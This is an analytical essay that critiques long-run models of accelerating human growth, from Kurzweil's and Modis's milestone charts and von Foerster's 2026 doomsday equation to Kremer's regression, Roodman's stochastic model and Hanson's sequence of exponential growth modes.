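Modis, one of Kurzweil's sharper critics, accuses him in *The Singularity Myth* of failing to check data carefully or estimate uncertainties. He also thinks the acceleration is about to end. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he points out that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. An S-shaped logistic curve put the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields. *The Rise and Possible Decline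 of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) already includes AI among the milestones and again finds that a slowdown may be near. Perhaps AI arrived early, but the revision also shows how freely a compiler can choose milestones, which weakens Modis's forecasts as much as Kurzweil's.

The writer Kevin Kelly makes a different objection to the chart. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he argues that it places the singularity in the present whenever someone draws it. Kurzweil's version stopped some decades short of the present, and when the journalist Kevin Drum extended the line, it suggested that the singularity was happening then. Kelly says that someone drawing the chart in 1800 would have found the same thing.

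Modis's list allows a rough test. The five intervals between milestones from the invention of agriculture to the Industrial Revolution last 55, 50, 41, 63 and 58 per cent of the time from their first milestone to 2000. Measured to 1800 instead, the figures are 56, 52, 45, 73 and 93 per cent. On a chart that covers nine powers of ten, Franklin's points would have looked about as straight as Kurzweil's and would have run towards his own day. Kelly is wrong that exponential growth is straight when both axes are logarithmic, since it levels off. His main point still holds, because an axis that measures time back from today has to end today.

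In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) accepts part of this criticism. He calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because a straight line on a logarithmic time axis cannot validly be extended. Extending a trend requires an ordinary time axis, and even then the forecaster must check that the trend can continue. He says the milestone chart shows only that acceleration has occurred. This answers Kelly's objection about the date, but not the problem of selection. If the compiler's habits can produce the line, it does not establish acceleration either.

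The most serious defence comes from the social scientist Andrey Korotayev. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, a new printing of an analysis from 2018, replaces the wait until the next milestone with its inverse, the number of milestones per year. He then lets a least-squares fit choose the reference date. For Modis's list the result is

$$\text{milestones per year} = \frac{2.054}{2029 - t}$$

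This curve accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation, against 28 per cent for an exponential. So the pattern is hyperbolic, although Kurzweil calls it exponential. Korotayev repeated the exercise on a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov and got a singularity date of 2027. Panov and Modis did not know of each other's work and shared no sources. Panov lists 20 events and Modis lists 27, and only the origin of life has the same name and date in both.

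These two very different lists give nearly the same curve, but people who compile lists independently can still share a habit of choosing a few events at every scale. Under the equation, the next milestone comes after slightly less than half of the remaining time, which is almost the same pattern as in the halving list. The high figure for the fit is weak evidence for the same reason. With about three events in each power of ten, most waits will be within a factor of ten of the ages, and over nine powers of ten almost any such list will fit closely.

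The agreement on the late 2020s is even less surprising. Moving the fitted date by 50 years does not visibly shift events from a million years ago on the plot, so the last few intervals between events largely determine the date. Both compilers ended their lists with events of the late twentieth century, a few decades apart, so the fitted date had to fall soon after.

Korotayev reads the date as an inflection point, after which the pace of change will begin to fall, rather than as an explosion. He also treats the milestone curve as closely akin to von Foerster's population curve. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Physical modelling of global macrosystems evolution*, object that these are different processes. Population itself grows hyperbolically, whereas only the rate of new milestones does. The total number of milestones grows far more slowly, by about the same amount for every tenfold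 cut in the time left before the date. The objection seems right, so the milestone lists are no evidence for a singularity in population or output.

### One divided by output

When *B* is 1, the reciprocal of a hyperbolically growing quantity falls in a straight line. In *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2016), Ron Nielsen, a researcher at Griffith University in Australia, plots the reciprocal of world output using Maddison's figures and finds such a line from 1000 to 1955. He concludes that there was no take-off and that the Industrial Revolution "had no impact" on the path of growth.

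Part of the argument in Nielsen (2017), *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, is sound. Nielsen draws one hyperbola on several kinds of axes. On linear axes, the curve seems to have a corner where slow growth turns into an explosion, but the corner disappears when he magnifies that part of the chart. The curve's doubling time falls from 540 years in the year 1000 to 40 years in 2000 without a break. The apparent bend therefore comes from the axes and can't be used to date a take-off.

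The reciprocal scale has the opposite fault. As output grows, its reciprocal shrinks towards zero, leaving less room to show any change. The table compares Nielsen's fitted line on the reciprocal scale with the same values on an ordinary logarithmic chart.

| Year | World output on Nielsen's line, billions of 1990 dollars | Height on the reciprocal chart (1000 = 100%) | Height on a logarithmic chart (1955 = 100%) |
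|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 120 | 100% | 0% |
| 1500 | 248 | 49% | 18% |
| 1820 | 770 | 16% | 46% |
| 1913 | 1,981 | 6% | 69% |
| 1955 | 6,837 | 2% | 100% |

Between 1820 and 1955, output on this line grows almost ninefold. This increase takes up 54 per cent of the height of the logarithmic chart and 14 per cent of the height of the reciprocal one.

Suppose that growth had stopped accelerating in 1820 and stayed at 0.66 per cent a year, the rate Nielsen's line implies for that date. Output in 1955 would then have been about $1.9 trillion instead of $6.8 trillion. This would lower the 1955 point by about a third of the height of a logarithmic chart, but move it by less than 5 per cent of the height of the reciprocal chart. The reciprocal chart would therefore look almost the same whether or not modern growth had taken hold, which makes a break hard to see without enlarging the corner.

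Nielsen knows that the scale magnifies differences between small values, and he enlarges parts of his charts and checks his fits on logarithmic charts. He calls the fit for world output remarkably good, although the figure for the year 1 is 77 per cent above the curve. The straight line also tests only whether *B* = 1, since the plot of the reciprocal is curved at any other value.

The squeeze is more extreme for population. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, starts in 10,000 BCE and concedes that the earlier era "dwarfed" the later one on this plot. By his fitted lines, everything since 500 CE falls in the bottom 2.5 per cent of the chart, and everything since 1750 in the bottom half of one per cent. He needs three straight lines, with transitions between 500 BCE and 500 CE and between 1200 and 1400. Across the first transition, the growth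 rate falls from 0.25 to 0.07 per cent a year. He calls this history remarkably stable, though someone else could fairly call it three separate regimes.

Even if the nineteenth-century data fell on a perfectly straight line, industry could have affected growth. On Nielsen's line, the growth rate of world output rises from 0.66 per cent a year in 1820 to 5.8 per cent in 1955, and that rise must have had a cause. Steam power and factories may have kept the economy on the line, and without them growth might have been slower.

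## Does a single accelerating curve fit the record?

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted one accelerating curve to about two thousand years of world population. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. In most species, they reasoned, crowding slows growth, as when fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food. People can cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster. To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and left out any that seemed to copy another. They then used least squares, which makes the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible in total. The result was

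$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The exponent is 1/*B*, where *B* is the scale effect, so *B* is 1.01 and the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population. The estimates typically lie about 7 per cent from the curve.

The stated error on this date was 5.5 years either way, so the "Friday, 13 November 2026" in the paper's full title was far more precise than the estimate justified. That day was von Foerster's birthday. In Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the choice a joke. The New York Times reported in 1960 that von Foerster had looked near the middle of the range for a suitable day and found a Friday the 13th, according to an extract in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026).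 The fitted date also looks suspicious, though, because 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November. Either the calculation happened to land on his birthday, or he adjusted the published figure to suit the joke, which would have made no practical difference given the size of the error.

Von Foerster and colleagues argued that the date was fairly stable. With the evidence available in their own times, they wrote, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backwards and got 200,000 people a million years ago, not far from Deevey's 125,000. The same formula puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age then estimated for the universe.

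The curve fits later estimates of ancient population less well. It gives 95 million people in 1 CE, while Kremer's series has 170 million and HYDE has 232 million. For 10,000 BCE, long before the fitted period, it gives 16 million, about four times the figure in either series. The 7 per cent therefore measures agreement with estimates published by 1960.

### What became of the 2026 forecast

The next table compares the formula with the actual population. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists the years in which population reached each billion up to 1999. The figure for 2026 comes from DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

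| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Yearly growth since the previous row, formula | Yearly growth since the previous row, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2026 (formula for 1 January) | 205 | 8.3 | 12.7% | 1.2% |

Population stayed fairly close to the formula for three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993, halfway to doomsday. But the growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. Until the mid-1970s, population grew faster than the formula required and built up a lead of about 14 per cent. It then grew more slowly than required, and the lead took nearly twenty years to disappear. Anyone comparing only the totals would still have thought, well into the 1980s, that the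 formula worked, although growth had by then stopped accelerating.

The gap then widened quickly. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The public health expert Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". He was right that it would fail, but it took three decades for the failure to become clear in the population totals.

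Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The paper does discuss lower birth rates, but only as something that society would have to bring about. Von Foerster and his coauthors calculated that holding population constant would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Population is still growing because death rates have fallen too.

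In October 2026, a month before the paper's predicted date, the economist Javier Birchenall assessed the paper in *Science*, the journal that had published it. In the passage that Slashdot reproduces, he calls its failure a cautionary tale about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". The middle of the twentieth century was exceptional because medicine and sanitation had quickly cut death rates in many countries where birth rates were still high. The date at which a fitted hyperbola becomes infinite depends heavily on the last few data points.

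Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, replies that Birchenall overlooks that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says he wanted to show how hopeless it is to extend a fixed model into the future, and to persuade people to limit population growth before the planet's limits did.

The text gives this reading some support. In their subtitle, von Foerster and colleagues make the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, and they end by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, is less sure after going through von Foerster's archive. The paper could have been a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick, and von Foerster never said which. He once mistook a joke letter about the paper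 for a serious one, and had to revise his withering reply when the editors told him.

The authors' motive doesn't affect how well their equation fits. But if Rocha is right, it is odd to treat von Foerster as a founder of the theory that one curve governs human growth, because he expected people to make growth depart from the curve.

### Johansen and Sornette's singularity in 2052

Forty years later, Johansen and Sornette tried again with more data. They used United Nations population figures from the year 0 to 1998, De Long's estimates of world output for the same period, and several stock-market indices, the longest starting in 1790.

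They found that the data hardly determine the date of a singularity. When they estimated it together with the other parameters, many solutions fitted almost equally well, with typical errors differing by only a few per cent. So they fixed the date in advance and checked how straight the data looked on doubly logarithmic axes. For population they tried 2030, 2040 and 2050. Later dates fitted recent centuries better but early ones worse.

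They also ran one fit to population with the date left free. It gave a date of 2078 and an exponent equivalent to a *B* of about 0.53, roughly half the value von Foerster's team had found. The date had moved by 51 years, more than nine times the earlier paper's margin of error. Much of the change probably comes from the extra decades of data, which include the start of the slowdown.

To pin the date down, Johansen and Sornette added waves to the curve. These log-periodic oscillations get shorter as the singularity approaches and are evenly spaced on a logarithmic time axis. They treated the oscillations as a real part of the process that could explain much of the scatter around the simple curve. They concluded that both population and the economy are consistent with a singularity in 2052, plus or minus 10 years. That narrow margin is reliable only if the waves are real, and Johansen and Sornette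 concede that an extra free parameter was certain to improve the fit.

Johansen and Sornette emphasize that their fits to population and output give the same date for the singularity. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because De Long calculated his early income figures from population growth. The output fit also uses a different equation, a power law for the *logarithm* of output, which makes output itself rise even more steeply near the singularity than the growth equation does. This fit also depends on the units. Measuring output in billions of dollars instead of dollars lowers every logarithm by the same amount, so data that followed a power law exactly would no longer follow one.

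In their view, a singularity marks an abrupt change of regime, and friction and the finite size of the world smooth the curve before anything becomes infinite. They put the peak of population growth at 1970, about 80 years before their date for the singularity, and suggested that the change had already begun. This view may be sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because continued acceleration would have confirmed the curve and they could count the slowdown as the start of the transition.

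### Kremer's regression

Several other authors have fitted similar curves to population or output. Roodman complains that they do not describe their methods precisely and apparently give no standard errors. (A standard error is roughly how far an estimate would typically move if chance had produced a different set of data.)

Kremer's 1993 paper is the exception, and it has the further advantage of not using a singularity date in the calculation. Kremer took population estimates going back a million years, with Deevey's figures for the earliest dates. He calculated average yearly growth between successive dates, then estimated how that growth depended on population at the start of each interval. (His causal theory was that more people produce more ideas.) Using data up to 1960, he estimated *B* at 1.22 with a standard error of 0.112.

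The estimate of *B*, 1.22, is almost eleven standard errors above zero. Taken literally, it means that a population ten times as large has a growth rate about seventeen times as high. It also implies an earlier singularity than von Foerster's. A population growing at 2 per cent a year, as the world's was in 1960, would become infinite in 41 years, which puts the singularity in about 2001.

The choice of 1960 as the last date matters a great deal because growth was near its peak then. In the following decades, population kept rising while its growth rate fell, the opposite of what a positive *B* implies. Leaving those decades out is reasonable for explaining how population grew before people began to limit their families, but it means the 1.22 figure cannot be evidence that the pattern continued after 1960.

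Roodman's own objection is to how the regression treats chance. The regression predicts a growth rate for each interval and attributes any difference from the actual rate to random error. But if growth depends on size, chance events in one century change growth in every later century.

Take an economy with *B* at 1 that is growing at 1 per cent a year and has 100 years left. Suppose a good harvest or a useful invention makes it 10 per cent larger at the start, or a plague makes it 10 per cent smaller.

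| Size of the economy | 10 per cent smaller at the start | No shock | 10 per cent larger at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| After 50 years | 1.6 | 2 | 2.4 |
| After 80 years | 3.2 | 5 | 9.2 |
| After 90 years | 4.7 | 10 | 110 |

After 90 years, the lucky economy here is eleven times as large as it would have been without the luck, whereas under exponential growth it would still be just 10 per cent ahead. Good luck changes the outcome far more than bad luck does, so the distribution of possible outcomes has a long tail of very high values.

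An ordinary regression misses this. It is also internally inconsistent, because if its equation holds for five-year steps, two such steps in a row do not give the equation it uses for ten-year steps. Kremer's intervals range from years to hundreds of thousands of years. Roodman does not show that this ruined Kremer's estimate, but it is a good reason to distrust the small standard error.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

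Roodman's remedy, in work he finished in June 2020 and posted as a preprint only in May 2026, was to let chance act at every moment. Informally, his model is

$$\text{growth rate} = s\,y^{B} + \delta + \varepsilon$$

The first term is the scale effect. The constant *δ* mainly represents depreciation, the steady loss of buildings, skills and people that new investment must replace. The last term, *ε*, is a random shock that takes a new value at each instant.

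The exact version describes *X* = *y* to the power −*B*, the quantity that falls in a straight line to zero when there are no shocks. With depreciation and chance included, it follows

$$dX = (c + bX)\,dt + \sqrt{2aX}\,dW$$

Here *c* is the steady downward pull, *b* comes from depreciation, and *dW* is the random shock, whose strength depends on *a*. *X* now drifts down irregularly instead of following a straight line, and a run of bad shocks can push it back up for centuries. The mathematician William Feller studied this equation in 1951, and the finance theorists Cox, Ingersoll and Ross later used it to model interest rates.

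The equation has an exact formula that gives the probability of each possible value of GWP at any later date, given its value at one date. The formula accounts for all the shocks in between and their consequences, so the equation suits a record as unevenly spaced as Roodman's, where the first two figures are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart. Roodman chose the parameters that make the actual series most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

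For GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. Within the model, that rules out both constant exponential growth (*B* = 0), which is eleven standard errors away, and strict proportionality (*B* = 1), which is nine away. The estimate is less than half of Kremer's, but it is for output rather than population and includes nearly sixty more years.

Roodman also used the model to generate alternative histories, starting from the GWP of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. In one of the first twenty, GWP explodes before 3000 BCE, while in others it has not exploded by 5000 CE. For the early case, he suggests imagining that someone invented the wheel a thousand years sooner and other breakthroughs followed. Over all possible histories from that starting point, the median date of explosion is 1527. If the simulations start from the GWP of 2019, the median is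 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

Over the 12,000 years, actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. Roodman calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen. It may well be, but he chose the parameters to match the same series, so the close fit is not an independent test.

The curve also fits recent data worse than a chart of GWP levels suggests. With *B* at 0.55 and 28 years left before the singularity, the growth equation implies that GWP was growing at about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. It had actually grown at about 3.7 per cent a year since 2000, and at that rate the same equation would put the singularity around 2069. The error runs the other way in the nineteenth century, when growth was faster than one would expect from earlier history.

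### A probability of 1 in 10⁶⁹

Roodman had hoped that adding chance to his model would make an explosion possible but not inevitable, yet it remained almost certain. In the model, the probability of never exploding is 1 in 100 million for an economy at the level of 10,000 BCE, and about 10 to the power of −69 for the economy of 2019.

This figure reflects only the chance that a long run of bad luck shrinks the economy until depreciation outweighs growth. That is the only way to avoid an explosion in the model, and it becomes less likely as the economy grows. GWP grew 46,000-fold between the two dates, and the probability of avoiding an explosion fell by 61 powers of ten, or about 13 for each tenfold growth in output. These odds come from extrapolating the equation far beyond any data.

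The model contains no chance that *B* falls to zero, that growth levels off at some limit, or that people start to behave differently. Roodman states that his projections allow for random events and for imprecise parameters, but not for uncertainty about the model's structure. Let *p* be the probability that the structure is right, and *q* the probability of no explosion if it is wrong. Then

$$P(\text{no explosion}) = p \times 10^{-69} + (1-p) \times q$$

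If someone is 99.9 per cent sure of the model and thinks that half of the alternatives never explode, the probability of no explosion is 1 in 2,000, and the 10⁻⁶⁹ has no effect on the answer. But 99.9 per cent is far too high, because the model predicts infinite output, which is impossible.

A model of this kind fitted to population data in 1960 would presumably also have shown an explosion to be almost certain. But the population growth rate peaked in 1968, without any run of disasters, because of a change that the equation left out.

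### Different exponents for the same history

The four main estimates are far apart.

| Fit | Data | *B* | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, 1 CE to the 1950s | 1.01 | 2026.87 ± 5.5 years |
| Kremer | Population, 1,000,000 BCE to 1960 | 1.22 | about 2001, if growth was 2 per cent in 1960 |
| Johansen and Sornette, date left free | Population, 0 to 1998 | 0.53 | 2078 |
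| Roodman | GWP, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 0.55 | 2047 ± 16 years |

All four values of *B* are well above zero, which is good evidence that growth was generally faster when the population or the economy was larger, but much weaker evidence for a single law. For population alone, *B* ranges from 0.53 to 1.22, so a tenfold increase in people multiplies the growth rate by between about three and seventeen, depending on the estimate. If one stable exponent had governed population growth all along, adding a few decades of data should not have changed the estimate so much. The single curve has plainly failed to fit population since about 1970. It is more likely to fit output, because growth in output has not slowed nearly as much.

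These methods would also find a positive *B* if growth had never accelerated continuously. Suppose the economy grew at one constant rate while it was small and at a higher constant rate once it was large. Over the whole record, growth would still be faster when the economy was larger, so a fitted curve would show a scale effect even though size made no difference to growth within either era.

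## Does a sequence of separate growth modes fit the record?

Economists routinely model single periods, such as the decades since 1950, as exponential growth. As far as Hanson knew, nobody had formally modelled the whole human record as a sequence of such periods before his paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. The figures below come from the May 2000 revision, one of several. The abstract of a newer version, from October, describes the same two models.

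He fitted both models to 54 estimates of world output, from 2 million BCE to 2000. The estimates are De Long's preferred series with newer population figures for prehistory. Only two of them are for dates before 10,000 BCE, so the first mode depends almost entirely on two guesses.

### Four exponentials added together

The first model is a plain sum:

$$Y(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} A_i\,2^{t/D_i}$$

*Y* is world output, *D* is the doubling time of each term, and *A* sets its size. Each term resembles a separate economy that grows independently at its own constant rate. A fast-growing term can be too small to notice for a very long time but eventually overtakes the slower ones. World growth is the average of the four rates, weighted by the size of each term, so it rises from one level to the next as the faster terms gain weight.

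| Mode | Doubling time | Date from which it is the largest term |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE |
| (no name) | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

In 10,000 BCE, the farming term is about one-seventieth of the hunting term and hardly affects world growth. It takes six more doublings, or 5,300 years, to catch up. Hanson thinks this fits the archaeological evidence, because farming populations seem to have grown for several thousand years before the world total turned upwards.

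He reports an average error of 1.8 per cent for this model and 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004. The 1.8 per cent is probably the average squared error in the logarithm of output, since a curve rebuilt from the doubling times and dates in the table gives roughly that number. If so, the typical gap between the curve and world output is about 14 per cent for the four exponentials and 37 per cent for the hyperbola. The typical gap can't be as small as 1.8 per cent, because De Long's series falls by 19 per cent between 1100 and 1300, and a sum of growing terms never falls. The rebuilt curve is about a third too low in 400 BCE and 30 per cent too high in 1300.

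That is still a large advantage, but the four exponentials have eight adjustable parameters, and a hyperbola has at most three. The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for comparing models, penalizes each extra parameter. With 54 data points, the penalty for five extra parameters is about 20 points, and the gain from the better fit is more than 90. That difference would be decisive if the errors were independent, but they come in long runs. The rebuilt curve is too low at all seven dates from 800 BCE to 200 CE, then too high at all six from 350 to 800. Hanson noticed these waves and put their length at 500 to 1,500 years. If the record contains only about ten independent errors, the gain shrinks to 17 points and the penalty to 12, so the modes are barely ahead.

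The data also favour separate growth modes before any model is fitted, because De Long's adjustment for new goods makes the industrial-era bend in the growth curve sharper, and Hanson's figures for prehistory show growth at a nearly constant rate.

### Modes that help or replace one another

Hanson could not say what the 58-year mode was. He suspected that the model needed it only to smooth the bend between farming and industry, because a plain sum turns too sharply. So he replaced the sum with a formula that economists use for combining inputs, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

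$$C = \left(x^{a} + y^{a}\right)^{1/a}$$

Here *x* is the older mode, *y* is the newer one, and the exponent *a* describes how they interact. If *a* is 1, the formula is the plain sum again. If *a* is very large, the total is the larger mode, and growth switches abruptly when one overtakes the other. If *a* is below 1, each mode makes the other more productive, so the total is larger than the sum of the two.

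The growth rate shows what *a* does to a transition:

$$g = (1-w)\,g_x + w\,g_y, \qquad w = \frac{y^{a}}{x^{a}+y^{a}}$$

The weight *w* on the new mode's growth rate climbs from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. Its climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 6.3 divided by *a* doublings of the new mode. That is six doublings for a plain sum, and fewer if the modes replace each other. As *a* approaches 0, the transition becomes endless, and the weight stays near a half. (Hanson writes that the two growth rates add up in that limiting case, but by his formula they average.)

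With this formula, three modes are enough:

| Mode | Doubling time | Midpoint of the transition | Exponent *a* | Time for the weight to go from 10 to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | | | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 2.4 | 2,400 years, or 2.6 farming doublings |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 | 430 years, or 68 industrial doublings |

Hanson calls the farming transition sharp and the industrial one smooth. The industrial transition was sharper in calendar years, but he compares each transition with the speed of the mode it leads to. He explains the difference by arguing that hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting, while farming and industry helped each other. Better farming released workers for industry, and industry improved farming.

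The average error is 1.7 per cent. Both models have eight parameters, and the second has a total squared error 8.5 per cent smaller. Given the long runs of errors, that difference is too small to choose between them. But the models differ greatly on the present. In the first, the economy has nearly reached its industrial growth rate, while in the second, which Hanson prefers, it is about halfway there and the growth rate will keep rising for another two centuries.

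### Which part of the economy is the industrial mode?

In *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a mailing-list comment on an earlier draft, Hal Finney (2000) asked how the old economy could still be larger than the new one when farmers were such a small part of the American population. He also doubted that industry could double every 6.3 years. Stock prices seemed to him a fair guide to industrial growth, and they had taken 15 to 20 years to double for most of the twentieth century.

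In a reply under the same title, Hanson (2000) answered the second point by arguing that growth midway through a transition has reached only about half its final speed, so the doubling time should be about 15 years. He promised to look into the first point, and by May he had changed his reading. He now wrote that much of the economy outside farming must also belong to the "old" mode.

The fitted numbers make even that reading hard to defend. In 2020, when the two terms are equal, the formula makes the total 2 to the power 1/*a* times as large as either, a factor of about 1,600. The old and new modes would each produce about $74 billion alone, but $117 trillion together. In 1730, the industrial term is worth a tenth of a cent, yet including it raises world output by 70 per cent. No real sector could have such an effect. The CES formula is a good way to draw a gradual transition, but its two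 terms can't be the sizes of an old economy and a new one.

The plain sum is easier to interpret. Its 15-year term is worth about $400 million in 1750, or 0.3 per cent of world output, which is at least a believable size for a young industry. Hanson looked for something that grew at the industrial rate before the world economy did, and found scientific journals. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He suggests that the new mode might be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, whereas earlier growth relied on seeds and tools passing from place to place.

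He rightly calls this evidence weak. Important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so anyone looking for a measure of science that doubled every 15 years was likely to find one. None of these three doubling times is close to 6.3 years. He proposes that some broader measure of scientific activity might come close, but he doesn't name one.

### How the models have predicted later growth

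Hanson checked both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next hundred years. The sum of four exponentials predicted a 35-fold increase in world output, and the actual increase was 37-fold. This looks impressive at first because the model predicted that growth would accelerate. Growth at the 1875 to 1900 rate would have produced only a 14-fold increase.

Some of that success must be luck. The industrial term was not yet the largest in 1900, so its doubling time had to come from the last few data points. A small error in that estimate makes a large difference over a century, since a term that doubles every 15 years grows 102-fold and one that doubles every 16 years grows 76-fold. Hanson also chose four terms after seeing the twentieth century, and someone in 1900 would have had no particular reason to use four.

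The target also depended partly on De Long's adjustment for new goods, without which output grew 19-fold in the twentieth century. The data before 1900 include the same adjustment, so the comparison is consistent, but it does not test against output as statisticians usually measure it.

The CES model did worse, with a 22-fold increase. When fitted only to data up to 1900, it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in about 2060, forty years later than when fitted to the full data. Its estimate of the final doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that such models estimate growth rates more reliably than dates.

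The years since 2000 provide a second test, and this time he could not have known the answer. By Roodman's figures, GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019. With the parameters in the tables above, the plain sum gives growth of about 2.4-fold, and the CES model gives 2.7-fold. But both models describe a series that includes new goods. If new goods kept adding 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, as De Long assumed for the previous two centuries, output grew 2.3-fold. The plain sum's estimate is close to that figure, while the CES model's is still well above it.

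| Growth in per cent a year | 1950–1975 | 1975–2000 | 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output, including new goods | 5.4 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Sum of four exponentials | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| CES model | 4.1 | 4.7 | 5.4 |

The trend in growth is a bigger problem for the CES model than the level of growth. If the world were in the middle of a long industrial transition, growth should have risen in each of these periods, but it was fastest in the first. The model puts growth at 5.7 per cent a year in 2020, on its way to 11.6 per cent, but no quarter-century in the series reached even 5.7 per cent. The model's 6.3-year doubling time has never been observed and comes entirely from the shape of the bend in its curve.

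Hanson could fairly answer that nineteen years are a small part of a transition that lasts more than four centuries, and that he had warned about the dates. Changing only the midpoint, to 2060, lowers the modelled growth rate for 2000 to 2019 to 4.2 per cent, close to the adjusted record, but it also makes modelled growth in the twentieth century too slow. A model whose dates can be adjusted in this way will take a long time to refute. Still, both of his models have done far better than the hyperbola he compared them with, in which output became infinite in 2004.

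### How many modes are there?

Hanson chose the number of modes by looking at the charts. He describes the four-term fit as "eyeball-pleasing" and says that a three-term fit was visibly much worse. The draft that Finney commented on had five terms, two of them for hunting modes before farming, the second of which took over in about 615,000 BCE. In April, Hanson (2000) announced that he had switched to newer estimates of prehistoric population, and one of the hunting modes disappeared.

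Changing a couple of uncertain figures was enough to remove an epoch of human history from the model. The later terms are much more stable, with doubling times of 860, 58 and 15 years in both versions, which gives some support to the method for the period with better data. But the 58-year term still has no agreed meaning. It may reflect countries industrialising at different times. If each country's growth jumped suddenly but the jumps were spread over two centuries, growth in the world total would speed up gradually, and a plain sum would need an extra term to fit it.

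Growth rates may also not have been constant within each mode. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly equal amounts instead of equal percentages, so its growth rate falls as its level rises. For the distant past, his model suggests a few breaks, around 1650, 1830 and 1930, after which the yearly gains became larger. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again found strong evidence for additive growth across countries and periods. History would then still divide into separate periods, but the growth rate within each would not be constant. The finding does not carry over directly to world output, which also grows when there are more workers and machines.

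### Why would a new mode begin?

A formula that describes several growth rates does not explain why a faster one should appear. Roodman points out that the sum does follow from a system of differential equations. In its simplest form, each part of the economy grows in proportion to its own size, and total output is the sum of the parts. Hanson did not use this system as a theory, however. Taken literally, it has the odd implication that the beginnings of farming and industry already existed among ape-like ancestors two million years ago and grew steadily until they became large enough to measure.

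The farming term in the plain sum, traced backwards, falls below one person's subsistence in about 23,000 BCE, and the industrial term in about 1420 CE. Before those dates the terms are too small to be meaningful, and removing them would not noticeably change the total. One can therefore reasonably say that each mode began later and grew exponentially from there. Something must then have started each mode, but the equations include no such event.

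Hanson suggests that an economy may be unable to adopt a faster way of growing until it is large, dense or technically advanced enough. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay that Finney (2004) passed on to a mailing list, Hanson writes that farming may have required a certain density of hunters, and industry a certain number of farmers. He counts fire, writing, cities and even the steam engine as events within a mode, because he thinks most big changes keep growth going without making it faster.

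*Growth Mode Jump Example*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes a model published in *Science* in which an isolated group gradually loses complex skills because learners copy imperfectly. Once groups live close enough together to copy one another, improvements outpace the losses, and art and sophisticated tools can last. Genetic estimates suggested that Africa, Europe and the Middle East had similar population densities when art and such tools first appeared in each, which makes a density threshold believable. However, the post concedes that population did not clearly grow faster after this change until farming arrived. Hanson's model of growth modes leaves the change out, although it is the best example of a threshold.

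He later proposed a test of that omission in *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias. He predicted that there had been no revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago, and that growth had accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming reached nearly full speed 5,000 years ago. He cited new archaeological finds in support, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites.

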